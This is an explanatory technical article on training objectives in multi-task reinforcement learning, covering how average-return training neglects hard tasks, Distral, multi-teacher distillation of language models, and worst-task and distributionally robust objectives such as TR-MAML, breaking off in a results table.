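# Training objectives that protect performance on the hardest tasks in multi-task reinforcement learning

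## How average performance hides failure on hard tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have mostly trained one program per problem. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains a single program for many problems at once, such as fifty jobs for one robot arm or fifty-seven video games. The usual goal is a high average score across all the problems, but a program can achieve that and still fail badly on a few. Researchers have proposed several other training objectives to prevent such failures or make them less likely.

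A *task*, in this field, is one complete environment, with its own dynamics (how it responds to actions), its own rewards and its own starting states. The same road in sunshine and in fog makes two tasks. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses actions. One run of the policy in one task is a *rollout*, and the total reward that the rollout collects is its *return*. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that a reward $r_t$ at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t r_t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Luck makes rollouts differ, so the natural measure of a policy $\pi$ on task $i$ is its expected return, the *task value*:

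$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the expectation runs over rollouts of $\pi$ in task $i$.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must take five steps to the right to reach a goal worth 1. At each step it slips with probability $p$, and a slip ends the run. Each value of $p$ is a task. Moving right is the best policy in all of them, and its task value is $(1-p)^5$, which is 0.59 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.17 when $p$ is 0.3. A single rollout returns either 1 or 0, so it takes many rollouts to see the difference. No amount of training can raise the value of the more slippery task above 0.17. Other tasks are hard only because a policy needs a lot of training to learn them, and a low score alone is not enough to tell the two kinds of task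 apart.

### Knowing the task and having to infer it

In standard multi-task reinforcement learning, the policy receives the state of the environment and a label for its task, often a list of zeros with a one in the task's position. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which the policy gets no label and must identify the task from experience. The survey's example is a robot chef that has to find the pots in an unfamiliar kitchen. A meta-reinforcement learning policy takes as input its whole history of observations, actions and rewards in the current task, and training rewards it for adapting quickly.

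A task label makes learning easier, but a policy that identifies tasks only by their position in a list has no information about a new task. Some settings fall in between. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games and used each game's index only to estimate returns during training. The policy did not receive the index and had to recognise the game from the screen. In all these settings, average performance can hide failure on hard tasks.

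### The average objective and a ten-task example

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the *task distribution*, the probabilities with which tasks turn up. The *average objective* is to find the policy with the highest mean task value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_i(\pi)\right], \qquad \text{or, for } k \text{ equally likely tasks,} \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i(\pi).$$

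Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks. The best achievable return is 100 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth, and training can produce any one of three policies.

| | Each of tasks 1–8 | Task 9 | Task 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 100 | 40 | 94 |
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Policy B | 85 | 80 | 30 | 79 |
| Policy C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average objective selects A, which fails completely on the tenth task. Switching to B would gain 30 points on that task but lose 140 across the other nine, and the mean weights every point equally. The tenth task could hardly have changed this choice, because it has probability 0.1 and a maximum return of 40, so failing it completely lowers the mean by at most 4 points. More generally, if returns cannot be negative, failure on a task with probability $p$ and best value $V^*$ lowers the mean by at most $pV^*$.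 Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, similarly warn that a model which minimises the average loss may do arbitrarily badly on difficult or rare tasks.

A policy that scored 100 on the first nine tasks and 40 on the tenth would have a mean of 94, so it would beat A on the average objective too. There are therefore two possible explanations when training ends with a policy like A. The tasks may compete, because the network is too small for all of them or because they call for incompatible behaviour. Or training may have stalled before it reached the best mean.

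Published scores often don't show whether a policy resembles A or performs more evenly across tasks. Researchers rank methods on Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, by mean success rate (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). On Meta-World's ten-task version, a mean of 70% could come from a policy that succeeds 70% of the time on every task, or from one that always solves seven tasks and never solves the other three.

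### Why joint training neglects hard tasks

**Rewards on different scales.** Every task's designer picks the units of its rewards, and those units leak into learning. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, each update to the network is proportional to

$$(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $G$ is the return, $b$ is a baseline (typically a prediction of the return) and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiply one task's rewards by a hundred, and its updates grow about a hundredfold.

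Hessel and colleagues measured how much damage this does to Atari agents, scoring random play as 0% and a human player as 100%. Their baseline agent's median score was 0.3% with the games' raw rewards and 107% when they normalised returns separately for each game. With the older remedy, clipping every reward to a small range, the same baseline reached 59.7%. But clipping changes the goal, since an agent may learn to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones. Games with sparse rewards also still produce smaller updates than games with plentiful ones.

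Robot-arm tasks show a similar effect. McLean and colleagues trained the same methods on Meta-World's older and newer sets of reward functions. In the older set, the reward per step for picking up and placing an object climbs to about 1,200. In the newer set it stops at 10, and returns are much more alike across tasks. A method called PaCo had an average success rate of 26.2% on the ten-task benchmark with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. Two other methods gained less, 13.5 and 21.8 points. The redesign also changed the shape of the rewards, so scale probably does not account for the whole difference.

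A routine normalising step can harm training if it pools returns from different tasks. If one task has returns near 1,000 and another near 10, subtracting the pooled mean of 505 gives every rollout in the second task a negative score, including the good ones, so training makes the good actions less likely. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) described this bias in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* and found that agents learned from less data when each task was normalised separately.

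**Interference between gradients.** When tasks share a network's parameters, an update that helps one task can hurt another. Suppose the gradient of one task's value is $(10, 0)$ and the gradient of a second task's value is $(-1, 1)$. Their average is $(4.5, 0.5)$. A small update of $\eta$ times this average raises the first task's value by about $45\eta$ and lowers the second's by about $4\eta$, so the mean rises even though the second task gets worse.

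Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, as it is here. They do not consider conflict harmful in itself, because a step along the averaged gradient still improves mean performance. They hypothesize that it does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high, meaning that the slopes change quickly along the step. The slopes then overestimate the gain on the dominant task and underestimate the loss on the other. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each conflicting gradient the component that opposes the other. In the example the two gradients become $(5, 5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a small step along their average, $(2.5, 3)$, improves both tasks.

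It is not clear how general the problem of interference between tasks is. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and coding, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes to its parameters. When the model learned by imitating given answers, the changes for different tasks overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.1 and above. With reinforcement learning, the cosines were around 0.00001, so the changes were practically at right angles. Reinforcement learning on one task also raised accuracy on the other three by an average of 2.3 points, while imitation lowered it by 5.1. This is decent evidence against interference as a universal explanation. But the study compared total changes from separate runs that all began with the same pretrained model, so its results may not apply to a robot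 controller learning ten tasks from scratch.

Even when tasks' gradients are at right angles, and so don't conflict, one task can dominate training because its gradients are much larger. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three sets of mathematics problems in equal proportions. Simple arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times larger than the harder sets did, as if its learning rate were 5.7 times higher. Yet in the second half of training, the model improved least on simple arithmetic. Differences in reward scale are not an obvious cause, because the algorithm already normalised its advantages (its estimates of how much better than expected each answer was). Wu and colleagues could not trace the imbalance to answer length or accuracy either.

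Joint training samples all tasks equally often by default, even though some may need much more practice than others. Suppose nine tasks need a million training steps each, a tenth needs ten million, and practice on one task doesn't help with another. Nineteen million steps would be enough in total, but an even split gives each task 1.9 million. The nine easy tasks then get almost twice what they need, and the hard one gets less than a fifth. *T3S* (2026), which proposes a scheduler for choosing tasks, also objects that under even sampling, simple tasks converge early and continue to use up training.

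Corrado and colleagues argue that this cause is distinct from gradient conflict, and their experiments support this. On six simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies, the methods differed only on the two hardest, Ant and Humanoid. Agents learned Humanoid more slowly when it received at most 17% of the sampling than when it received 25–35%. Only the sampler that gave Ant 40–70% for the first 50 million steps solved it, while the competing samplers, which gave it roughly 30%, made no progress. Every method normalised advantages separately for each task, so reward scale is an unlikely explanation. In a further test on four small grid mazes, each task had its own network, so gradients from different tasks could not interfere with each other. Shifting data towards the harder mazes still sped up learning.

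### When a few bad tasks matter

Maximising the mean return may be right when one owner collects the returns from every task and can offset bad results with good ones. It is no longer right when different people depend on different tasks, or when a single failure can't be repaired. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a product that performs poorly for 10% of its clients, which may put off new clients however good the average is. Its other examples are medical treatment and driving, where a car should be safe on every road even if that makes it more cautious than necessary on some. Policy B in the table makes a similar trade-off. The mean is also a poor objective for the robot chef, because a household where the robot fails gains nothing from its success in other kitchens.

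The mix of tasks may also change after training. If the tenth task becomes more common and the other nine remain equally likely, policy B has a higher mean than policy A once the tenth task makes up more than about 34% of the total. At 50%, B's mean is 57 and A's is 50. Collins and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that the mix will be the same in training and in use.

### Three meanings of "robust"

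Schnitzer and colleagues, whose method certifies a policy after training, group three earlier papers as risk-aware or robust alternatives to the average objective. The word "robust" appears in all three titles, but with different meanings.

Collins and colleagues consider a model robust when its loss on its worst training task is as low as possible, which also protects it against any change in the mix of those tasks. They tested this on sine-curve fitting and image classification, not on reinforcement learning. Greenberg and colleagues work on meta-reinforcement learning and maximise the mean task value over the worst share of tasks, rather than the value of the single worst task. The user sets the size of that share.

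*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) uses "robust" in another sense, for a method that learns reliably across repeated runs and across settings such as the learning rate. The paper addresses erratic joint training, in which some runs fail to learn and others learn and then get worse. Distral's objective adds up the returns from all tasks, with extra terms that tie the tasks' policies to a shared one, so a point gained on an easy task can still make up for a point lost on a hard one. Any protection that Distral gives a hard task therefore comes indirectly, through steadier training.

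## Stabilising joint training with a shared policy: Distral

Distral ("distill and transfer learning") trains a separate policy for each task and a shared policy that captures what the task policies have in common. Each task policy learns from its task's rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the shared policy. Teh and colleagues designed the method because joint training often makes individual tasks harder to learn, which they attribute to interfering gradients or to one task dominating the rest. All tasks must have the same states and actions, but their dynamics and rewards can differ.

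### The objective

Call the shared policy $\pi_0$ and the policy for task $i$ $\pi_i$. With $n$ tasks, Distral maximises

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left( r_t - c_{\text{KL}} \log\frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} - c_{\text{Ent}} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t) \right)\right].$$

The coefficients $c_{\text{KL}}$ and $c_{\text{Ent}}$ weight the two extra terms. When both are zero, the objective is the sum of the task values, and no term connects the tasks.

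The term with $c_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each action the task policy takes, we divide the task policy's probability of taking it by the shared policy's probability, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. If the shared policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, a task policy that always goes left has a divergence of $\log(1/0.9) = 0.11$, and one that always goes right has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$. So a task policy will adopt behaviour that is unusual for the shared policy only if the extra reward makes up for the penalty.

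The term with $c_{\text{Ent}}$ is a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

### Alternating between the tasks and the shared policy

In a problem small enough to store every state in a table, Distral can alternate between two steps. It first holds the shared policy fixed, which splits the objective into a separate problem for each task. The best task policy then has the form

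$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta Q_i(s,a)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_{\text{KL}}}{c_{\text{KL}} + c_{\text{Ent}}}, \quad \beta = \frac{1}{c_{\text{KL}} + c_{\text{Ent}}}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ of task $i$, counting later penalties and bonuses as well as rewards. An action becomes more likely if it has a high value in this task or a high probability under the shared policy. Teh and colleagues estimate $Q_i$ with soft Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that replaces the maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum.

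Distral then holds the task policies fixed and updates the shared one. In each state, the best shared policy is the average of the task policies, weighted by how often each visits that state. Training one policy to reproduce the action probabilities of others is called *policy distillation*. Earlier methods did this once, to compress trained policies into a single network. Distral uses the shared policy in the next round of task learning, so a behaviour learned on one task can spread to the others.

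This alternation can be slow with deep networks, so Teh and colleagues updated all the policies together by gradient ascent in their larger experiments. Some versions also used a "two-column" design, in which each task policy adds its own network's output to the shared network's output. Whatever the shared policy learns is then immediately available in every task.

The entropy bonus matters most when tasks differ in difficulty. The agent may solve an easy task before it finds any reward in the harder ones. The hard tasks' policies then have no rewards to learn from, so the KL penalty pulls them towards the shared policy, which has converged on the easy task's solution. If that solution is deterministic, the agent will repeat the same actions in the hard tasks and may never reach a reward there. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because it is zero when all the policies are identical. The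 entropy bonus keeps every policy partly random, so the agent continues to explore.

### Results on mazes, navigation and laser-tag

A small grid world shows how sharing can help exploration. Two rooms are joined by a corridor, and each task has its goal in a different place. The shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, which is useful whenever the goal is in the other room. Distral learned significantly faster than an agent that learned each task separately.

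The main experiments used first-person 3D environments. Teh and colleagues compared four versions of Distral, with and without the entropy bonus and the two-column design, against three baselines that used A3C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. One baseline trained a separate policy for each task, another trained a single policy on all tasks, and the last used two columns without the KL penalty. On each set of tasks, they ran each algorithm four times for each of nine combinations of learning rate and entropy cost, for a total of 36 runs.

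| Tasks | Differences between tasks | Distral against one A3C policy for all tasks | Distral against separate A3C policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes | Low | Faster, higher final scores, more stable | Faster, higher final scores |
| 4 navigation and memory tasks | Medium | Higher final scores, more stable | Higher final scores |
| 8 laser-tag levels | High | Clearly better | Not significantly better |

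On the mazes, the single-policy and two-column baselines learned erratically. A much larger share of the 36 Distral runs ended with good returns, and the two-column version with the entropy bonus was the most reliable. Versions without the bonus learned faster at first but finished with lower returns, probably because they stopped exploring too early. This is good evidence that Distral is less sensitive to its settings and to chance than ordinary joint training.

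The laser-tag levels differ more, and some require skills such as jumping. The best baseline on these levels was separate training, so sharing brought no clear benefit. In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2017), one reviewer doubted that the method would suit tasks with very different policies and called its improvement on the 3D tasks minimal. Another pointed out that "robustness" in reinforcement learning normally means optimising against unknown dynamics, often for the worst case, which Distral does not do.

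These scores also come mostly from the task policies, which, unlike the shared policy, are useful only if the agent knows which task it faces. On the mazes, the shared policy was more stable than the single A3C policy, but it did worse in the versions with the entropy bonus, which let the task policies move further from it.

### Why adding up returns does not protect the worst task

Distral's return term is a sum, so it favours policy A over policy B in the earlier ten-task example, just as the average objective does. Distral gives each task its own policy, so the tasks need not compete, but the KL penalty can still make them do so.

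Suppose ten tasks each last one step and offer two actions. Going left earns a reward $r$ in nine of them, going right earns $r$ in the tenth, and the wrong action earns nothing. Leave out the entropy bonus for now. If the shared policy goes left with probability $p$, the best task policies bring the objective to

$$J(p) = c_{\text{KL}}\left[\,9\log\left(p e^{x} + 1 - p\right) + \log\left(p + (1-p)e^{x}\right)\right], \qquad x = \frac{r}{c_{\text{KL}}}.$$

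This function is concave in $p$. If $e^x$ is below 9, that is, if $r$ is below about $2.2\,c_{\text{KL}}$, the function is still rising at $p = 1$, so the optimum is for all ten policies to go left every time. The tenth task then scores zero, although it has its own policy and is trivial to solve. If $r$ is ten times $c_{\text{KL}}$, the tenth policy goes right more than 99.9% of the time.

Adding an entropy bonus changes the outcome. The table shows how often the policies choose correctly when $r = 2c_{\text{KL}}$.

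| | Each of the nine tasks | Tenth task | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| KL penalty and an entropy bonus of equal weight | 85% | 57% | 82% |

The bonus prevents failure on the tenth task here but lowers the mean. It works by making all the policies more random and weakening the pull of the shared policy, whether or not any task is failing. Tasks with small rewards and unusual solutions are most at risk. Teh and colleagues mention that the coefficients could differ between tasks to allow for different reward scales, but that would add more settings to tune.

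Distral may still help weak tasks in practice. A task with its own policy is less exposed to gradients from easier tasks, and a shared policy that can already cross a corridor makes distant rewards easier to find. If joint training fails on a hard task because another task dominates, preventing this could raise the lowest task value without an explicitly risk-averse objective.

It is unclear from the published results whether Distral improved performance on the weakest tasks. The appendix plots a learning curve for every task, but the paper gives no final scores for individual tasks and does not discuss this question. Teh and colleagues also chose each algorithm's settings by its learning curve averaged over tasks, so they could have picked settings that worked poorly on one task.

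### Distilling specialist language models into one

Developers of large language models now use a related procedure, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. They start from one model, train a separate specialist by reinforcement learning for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then distil the specialists into a single student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing a stage of joint reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each.

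The student writes a response to a prompt, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in it. If the specialist gives a token probability 0.5 and the student gave it 0.25, the token scores $\log(0.5/0.25) = 0.69$, and training makes it more likely. The score is negative if the specialist's probability is lower than the student's. The student learns from its own responses because a model that only imitates its teachers' responses gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which then accumulate. *REGEN* (2026) traces both this problem and the remedy of training on the student's own behaviour to older work on imitation learning.

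DeepSeek-V4's objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and the weight $w_i$ typically depends on the specialist's importance. Like Distral's objective, this is a sum, so a close match in one domain can make up for a poor match in another. Unlike Distral, the procedure keeps the specialists fixed while the student learns.

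Some newer versions restore the feedback. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a second generation of mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student, then distilled those too. The student recovered 94% of the original specialists' average gain over the starting model after one round and 99% after two. *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Distral. Throughout training, each specialist alternates between practising its own domain and learning from the others, and a final step merges their parameters.

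Keeping teachers and student close appears to matter, as it does in Distral. Gu and colleagues distilled the same image-reasoning specialist into several students and found that students gained more when their likely next tokens overlapped more with the teacher's (a correlation of 0.89). When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger outside model, the student's mathematics scores fell, in one variant to below 1%.

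#### Results for individual domains

In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, distillation protected the weakest domain better than joint reinforcement learning. The distilled student recovered 91% to 95% of the specialist's gain in each of three domains, while joint training recovered 84% to 91%. However, joint training scored slightly higher on one of the two mathematics competitions.

Results were less even for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the distilled student with the best teacher on twelve benchmarks. The student did better on eight benchmarks and was 0.2 points behind on average. But it was 6.3 points behind on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 before distillation to 86.2 after.

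Failures are larger in smaller models. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distilled three specialists into a three-billion-parameter model. Plain distillation closed 53% of the gap to the specialist in mathematics, 40% in coding and only 23% in instruction following.

| | Starting model | Plain distillation | Rebalanced distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.95 | 21.26 | 22.42 | 24.24 |
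| Coding | 17.60 | 19.26 | 21.73 | 21.73 |
| Instruction following | 41.46 | 43.64 | 49.58 | 51.08 |

The main cause was response length. Instruction-following answers averaged about 400 tokens and the others about 10,500. Every token counted equally in training, so instruction following provided only 1% of the training signal despite making up 20% of the prompts. Conflict between the teachers seems to have mattered little, since they disagreed strongly on 0.6% of tokens and removing the tokens with the most disagreement made the student worse. Gao and colleagues gave each domain an equal share of the signal, which helped instruction following and barely changed the other scores. Their full method also shifts weight towards whichever domain is furthest from its teacher and keeps the training scores up to date as the student changes.

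The average score can even rise while performance in one domain collapses. In *P²-MOPD*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) distilled specialists in medicine, law, finance and instruction following into a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a single run of plain distillation, the mean score rose from 38.1 to 40.4 while the score on medical questions fell from 44.1 to 5.2. Starting from a blend of the specialists' parameters prevented the collapse, but the model still recovered only 32% of the medical specialist's gain.

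A student that started from the same blend and trained only on medical prompts did no better in medicine, so interference was not the main reason here either. Ordinary updates hardly moved the student's parameters in the direction from the starting model to the medical specialist. The proposed method learns how much of each specialist's parameters to mix in, alongside the usual updates. It raised recovery in the worst domain to 88% and the mean score from 56.6 to 58.7, though finance lost 1.4 points.

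*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that one student recovered 97% of the average gain of six specialists in text and images, compared with 80% for the strongest earlier method. Its method weights all specialists equally and concentrates on questions that they can answer but the student can't. A final stage gives extra training to the abilities that still lag.

A student model can recover most of its teacher's performance in a domain and still get worse at the hardest problems. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematics teachers into an eight-billion-parameter model. Across experiments, the students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks but scored 2–16% below the starting model on harder competition problems. This result partly follows from how the benchmarks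 were grouped, because the "harder" group consists of those on which at least one specialist had itself got worse. But students of a larger general-purpose model, which was better than the starting model on most of the tests, also scored 3.7% below the starting model on the harder group. Combining a stronger teacher with broader training data removed the loss.

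## Optimising for the single worst task

Distral and the later distillation methods add up scores across tasks. The *worst-task objective* instead judges a policy only on the task where it does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,k} V_i(\pi).$$

Researchers also call it the max-min objective, or min-max when they work with losses, which should be low, instead of returns.

In the ten-task example, the lowest task value is 0 for policy A, 30 for policy B and 40 for policy C. The worst-task objective therefore selects C, which scores only 40 on every task. Compared with B, C gains 10 points on the tenth task but loses a total of 400 across the other nine, so the mean falls from 79 to 40.

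The objective ranks a policy that scores 100 on the first nine tasks and 40 on the tenth no higher than one that scores 40 on all ten, because both have a lowest score of 40. No policy can score more than 40 on the tenth task, so once a policy reaches 40 on every task, further improvement doesn't raise the objective. An impossible task makes the problem worse, because if every policy scores zero on it and returns can't be negative, all policies tie. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by minimising the shortfall from the best achievable return, which a later section covers.

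### An adversary who chooses the mix of tasks

The worst-task objective has a second form, which most training algorithms use. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the probability $q_i$ of each task, trying to make the mean task value as low as possible. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest component, so for every mix

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i V_i(\pi)\ \ge\ \min_i V_i(\pi).$$

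The adversary can reach this lower limit by giving the worst task probability 1. The lowest mean that the adversary can force is therefore exactly the lowest task value. Since this is true of every policy, the two problems have the same solutions:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_i V_i(\pi)\ =\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i V_i(\pi).$$

The adversary would choose the tenth task every time against policy B, giving a mean of 30, whereas policy C's mean is 40 under every mix of tasks. A policy's mean can't fall below its worst-task value, however common the hardest task becomes, so a good worst-task value also protects the policy against changes in the mix.

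The second form is also easier to optimise. The gradient of the minimum jumps wherever a different task becomes the worst. The weighted sum has no such jumps, so an algorithm can adjust the policy and the probabilities together with ordinary gradient steps.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

*Distributionally robust optimisation* studies decisions that depend on an uncertain probability distribution. Its central idea is to let an adversary choose the probabilities. The decision-maker specifies an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution that seems possible, and then looks for the decision with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance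 of demand are known.

In multi-task learning, each distribution is a mix of tasks. An ambiguity set that contains only the training mix gives the average objective, while one that contains every possible mix gives the worst-task objective. Sets of intermediate size give a compromise between the two.

The ten-task example shows how much the choice of set matters. Suppose the tenth task's probability can be anything from 10% up to some limit, and the other nine tasks split the rest equally.

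| Limit on the tenth task's share | Policy with the best worst-case mean |
|---|---|
| Below 34% | A |
| 34% to 82% | B |
| Above 82% | C |

So C is the right choice only for someone who thinks that the tenth task could make up more than four-fifths of the total. Kuhn and colleagues report that considering only worst cases can be too conservative in practice, and that this concern led researchers to distributionally robust methods. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) warns that these methods can also be too conservative when the ambiguity set is too broad, because the model is then trained to handle implausible distributions.

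The worst-task objective covers every possible mix of the training tasks, including a mix containing only the tenth task. That mix is realistic for a user who faces only one task, like the household with the robot chef.

### Why it is not enough to find the worst mix

Working out the adversary's best mix in advance and then training on it with the average objective can fail, as a small example in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows. The agents in the paper receive several rewards in one environment. This is equivalent to having several tasks that differ only in their rewards, with a policy that can't tell which task it is in.

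In the example, there are three actions and two tasks.

| | Reward in task 1 | Reward in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 |

The policy with the highest worst-task reward chooses action 1 or 2 with equal probability, which earns 1.5 per step in both tasks. The adversary's best mix is half of each task. Always taking action 1 also earns 1.5 per step on average against that mix, but it earns nothing in task 2. Ordinary training on the worst mix could therefore produce a policy that fails completely on one of the tasks.

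The example also shows that the order of moves can matter. If the policy must always take the same action and the adversary sees it before choosing a mix, the best possible result is 1, from action 3. If the adversary must choose first, the policy can get 1.5. The difference disappears if the policy can randomise. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this is true for any finite collection of small environments with a fixed time limit. In one of their experiments, on sets of sixteen small environments, the policy optimised for the worst mix had a significantly smaller worst-case shortfall than the policy optimised for an equal mix.

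Park and colleagues solve the problem by giving the policy an entropy bonus, like the one in Distral. When policies are otherwise tied, a small bonus favours the most random one, so the best response to the adversary's mix becomes almost exactly the coin toss.

### TR-MAML

Collins and colleagues applied the adversary form to *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), a 2017 method that looks for initial parameters $w$ from which a model can learn a new problem in very few gradient steps. They call the resulting training algorithm task-robust MAML, or TR-MAML.

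In their setting, a task is a family of similar small learning problems. For each problem $j$ in task $i$, the model takes one gradient step on a handful of examples,

$$w'_{ij} = w - \lambda \nabla f_{ij}(w),$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the size of the step. The loss of the adapted model $w'_{ij}$ on fresh examples is the one that counts. Call its average over the problems in task $i$ $F_i(w)$. MAML minimises the mean loss over all the training problems, and TR-MAML solves

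$$\min_{w}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i F_i(w).$$

Training starts with equal weights $q_i$ and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks uniformly, and one problem from each.
2. Adapt the model to each problem with one gradient step, and measure its loss on fresh examples.
3. Move $w$ downhill on these losses, with each task's gradient multiplied by its weight $q_i$.
4. Raise the weight of each sampled task in proportion to its loss, then move the weights to the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

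The last step is gradient ascent for the adversary, because the derivative of the weighted sum with respect to $q_i$ is $F_i(w)$. Suppose three tasks have losses of 1, 1 and 4 and equal weights, and the adversary's step size is 0.1. If the batch includes all three tasks, one update changes the weights to 0.23, 0.23 and 0.53. If the losses stayed the same, the third task would have all the weight after four updates. Normally the model improves on the third task as training continues, and the task's weight stops growing once its loss is no higher than the others. The extra computation is small, and Collins and colleagues found no significant difference in running time between the two methods.

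#### How fast it converges

In the simplest case, every $F_i$ is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also global. Collins and colleagues measure progress by the *duality gap*, which is the model's loss under its worst mix minus the lowest loss any model could achieve under the current mix. The gap is zero only when the model and the mix are both optimal. TR-MAML reduces the expected gap to $\epsilon$ after a number of gradient computations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the gap takes four times as much computation. This is the best possible rate for problems of this type.

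The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Training is only guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient with respect to the model is no larger than $\epsilon$ and the mix is within $\delta$ of the worst one for that model. The number of gradient computations needed is proportional to the larger of $1/\epsilon^5$ and $1/\delta^5$, so halving both errors takes 32 times as many. The model at that point may still be poor, because a small gradient only means that small changes won't improve it much.

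Collins and colleagues add that the optimisation problem may be hard to solve when there are very many tasks, and they suggest defining tasks broadly so that each covers many similar problems. But $F_i$ is an average over the problems in a task, so a broad task can hide failure on its hardest problems, just as the average objective hides failure on the hardest tasks.

#### What the generalisation theorem covers

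Collins and colleagues also bound the loss on a new task that is a mixture of the training tasks, where each problem comes from training task $i$ with fixed probability $a_i$. The model's loss on the new task is then the average of its losses on the training tasks, weighted by $a_i$, which can't exceed the largest of those losses. Because the model has seen only a sample of problems from each task, the full bound adds terms that shrink as the sample grows.

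The condition is restrictive. If one training task consists of sine curves with an amplitude of 1 and another of curves with an amplitude of 5, a task that draws half its curves from each is a mixture of the two, but a task made up of curves with an amplitude of 3 is not. Similarly, if a robot is trained on icy floors and dry floors, the guarantee covers any proportion of icy and dry floors but does not cover damp ones.

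### Results on sine curves and alphabets

Both of Collins and colleagues' experiments use supervised learning, where the model learns from correct answers instead of rewards. In the first, the model predicted a sine curve from five or ten points on it. Curves with larger amplitudes are harder to fit. The training set had 95 easy tasks, with amplitudes between 0.1 and 1.05, and five hard ones, with amplitudes between 4.95 and 5. The test set had 490 tasks across the whole range. The theorem doesn't apply to most of them because their amplitudes fall between the two training groups.

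| Mean squared error on test tasks | MAML | TR-MAML |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points, mean over tasks | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 5 points, worst task | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| 10 points, mean over tasks | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 10 points, worst task | 2.57 | 1.68 |

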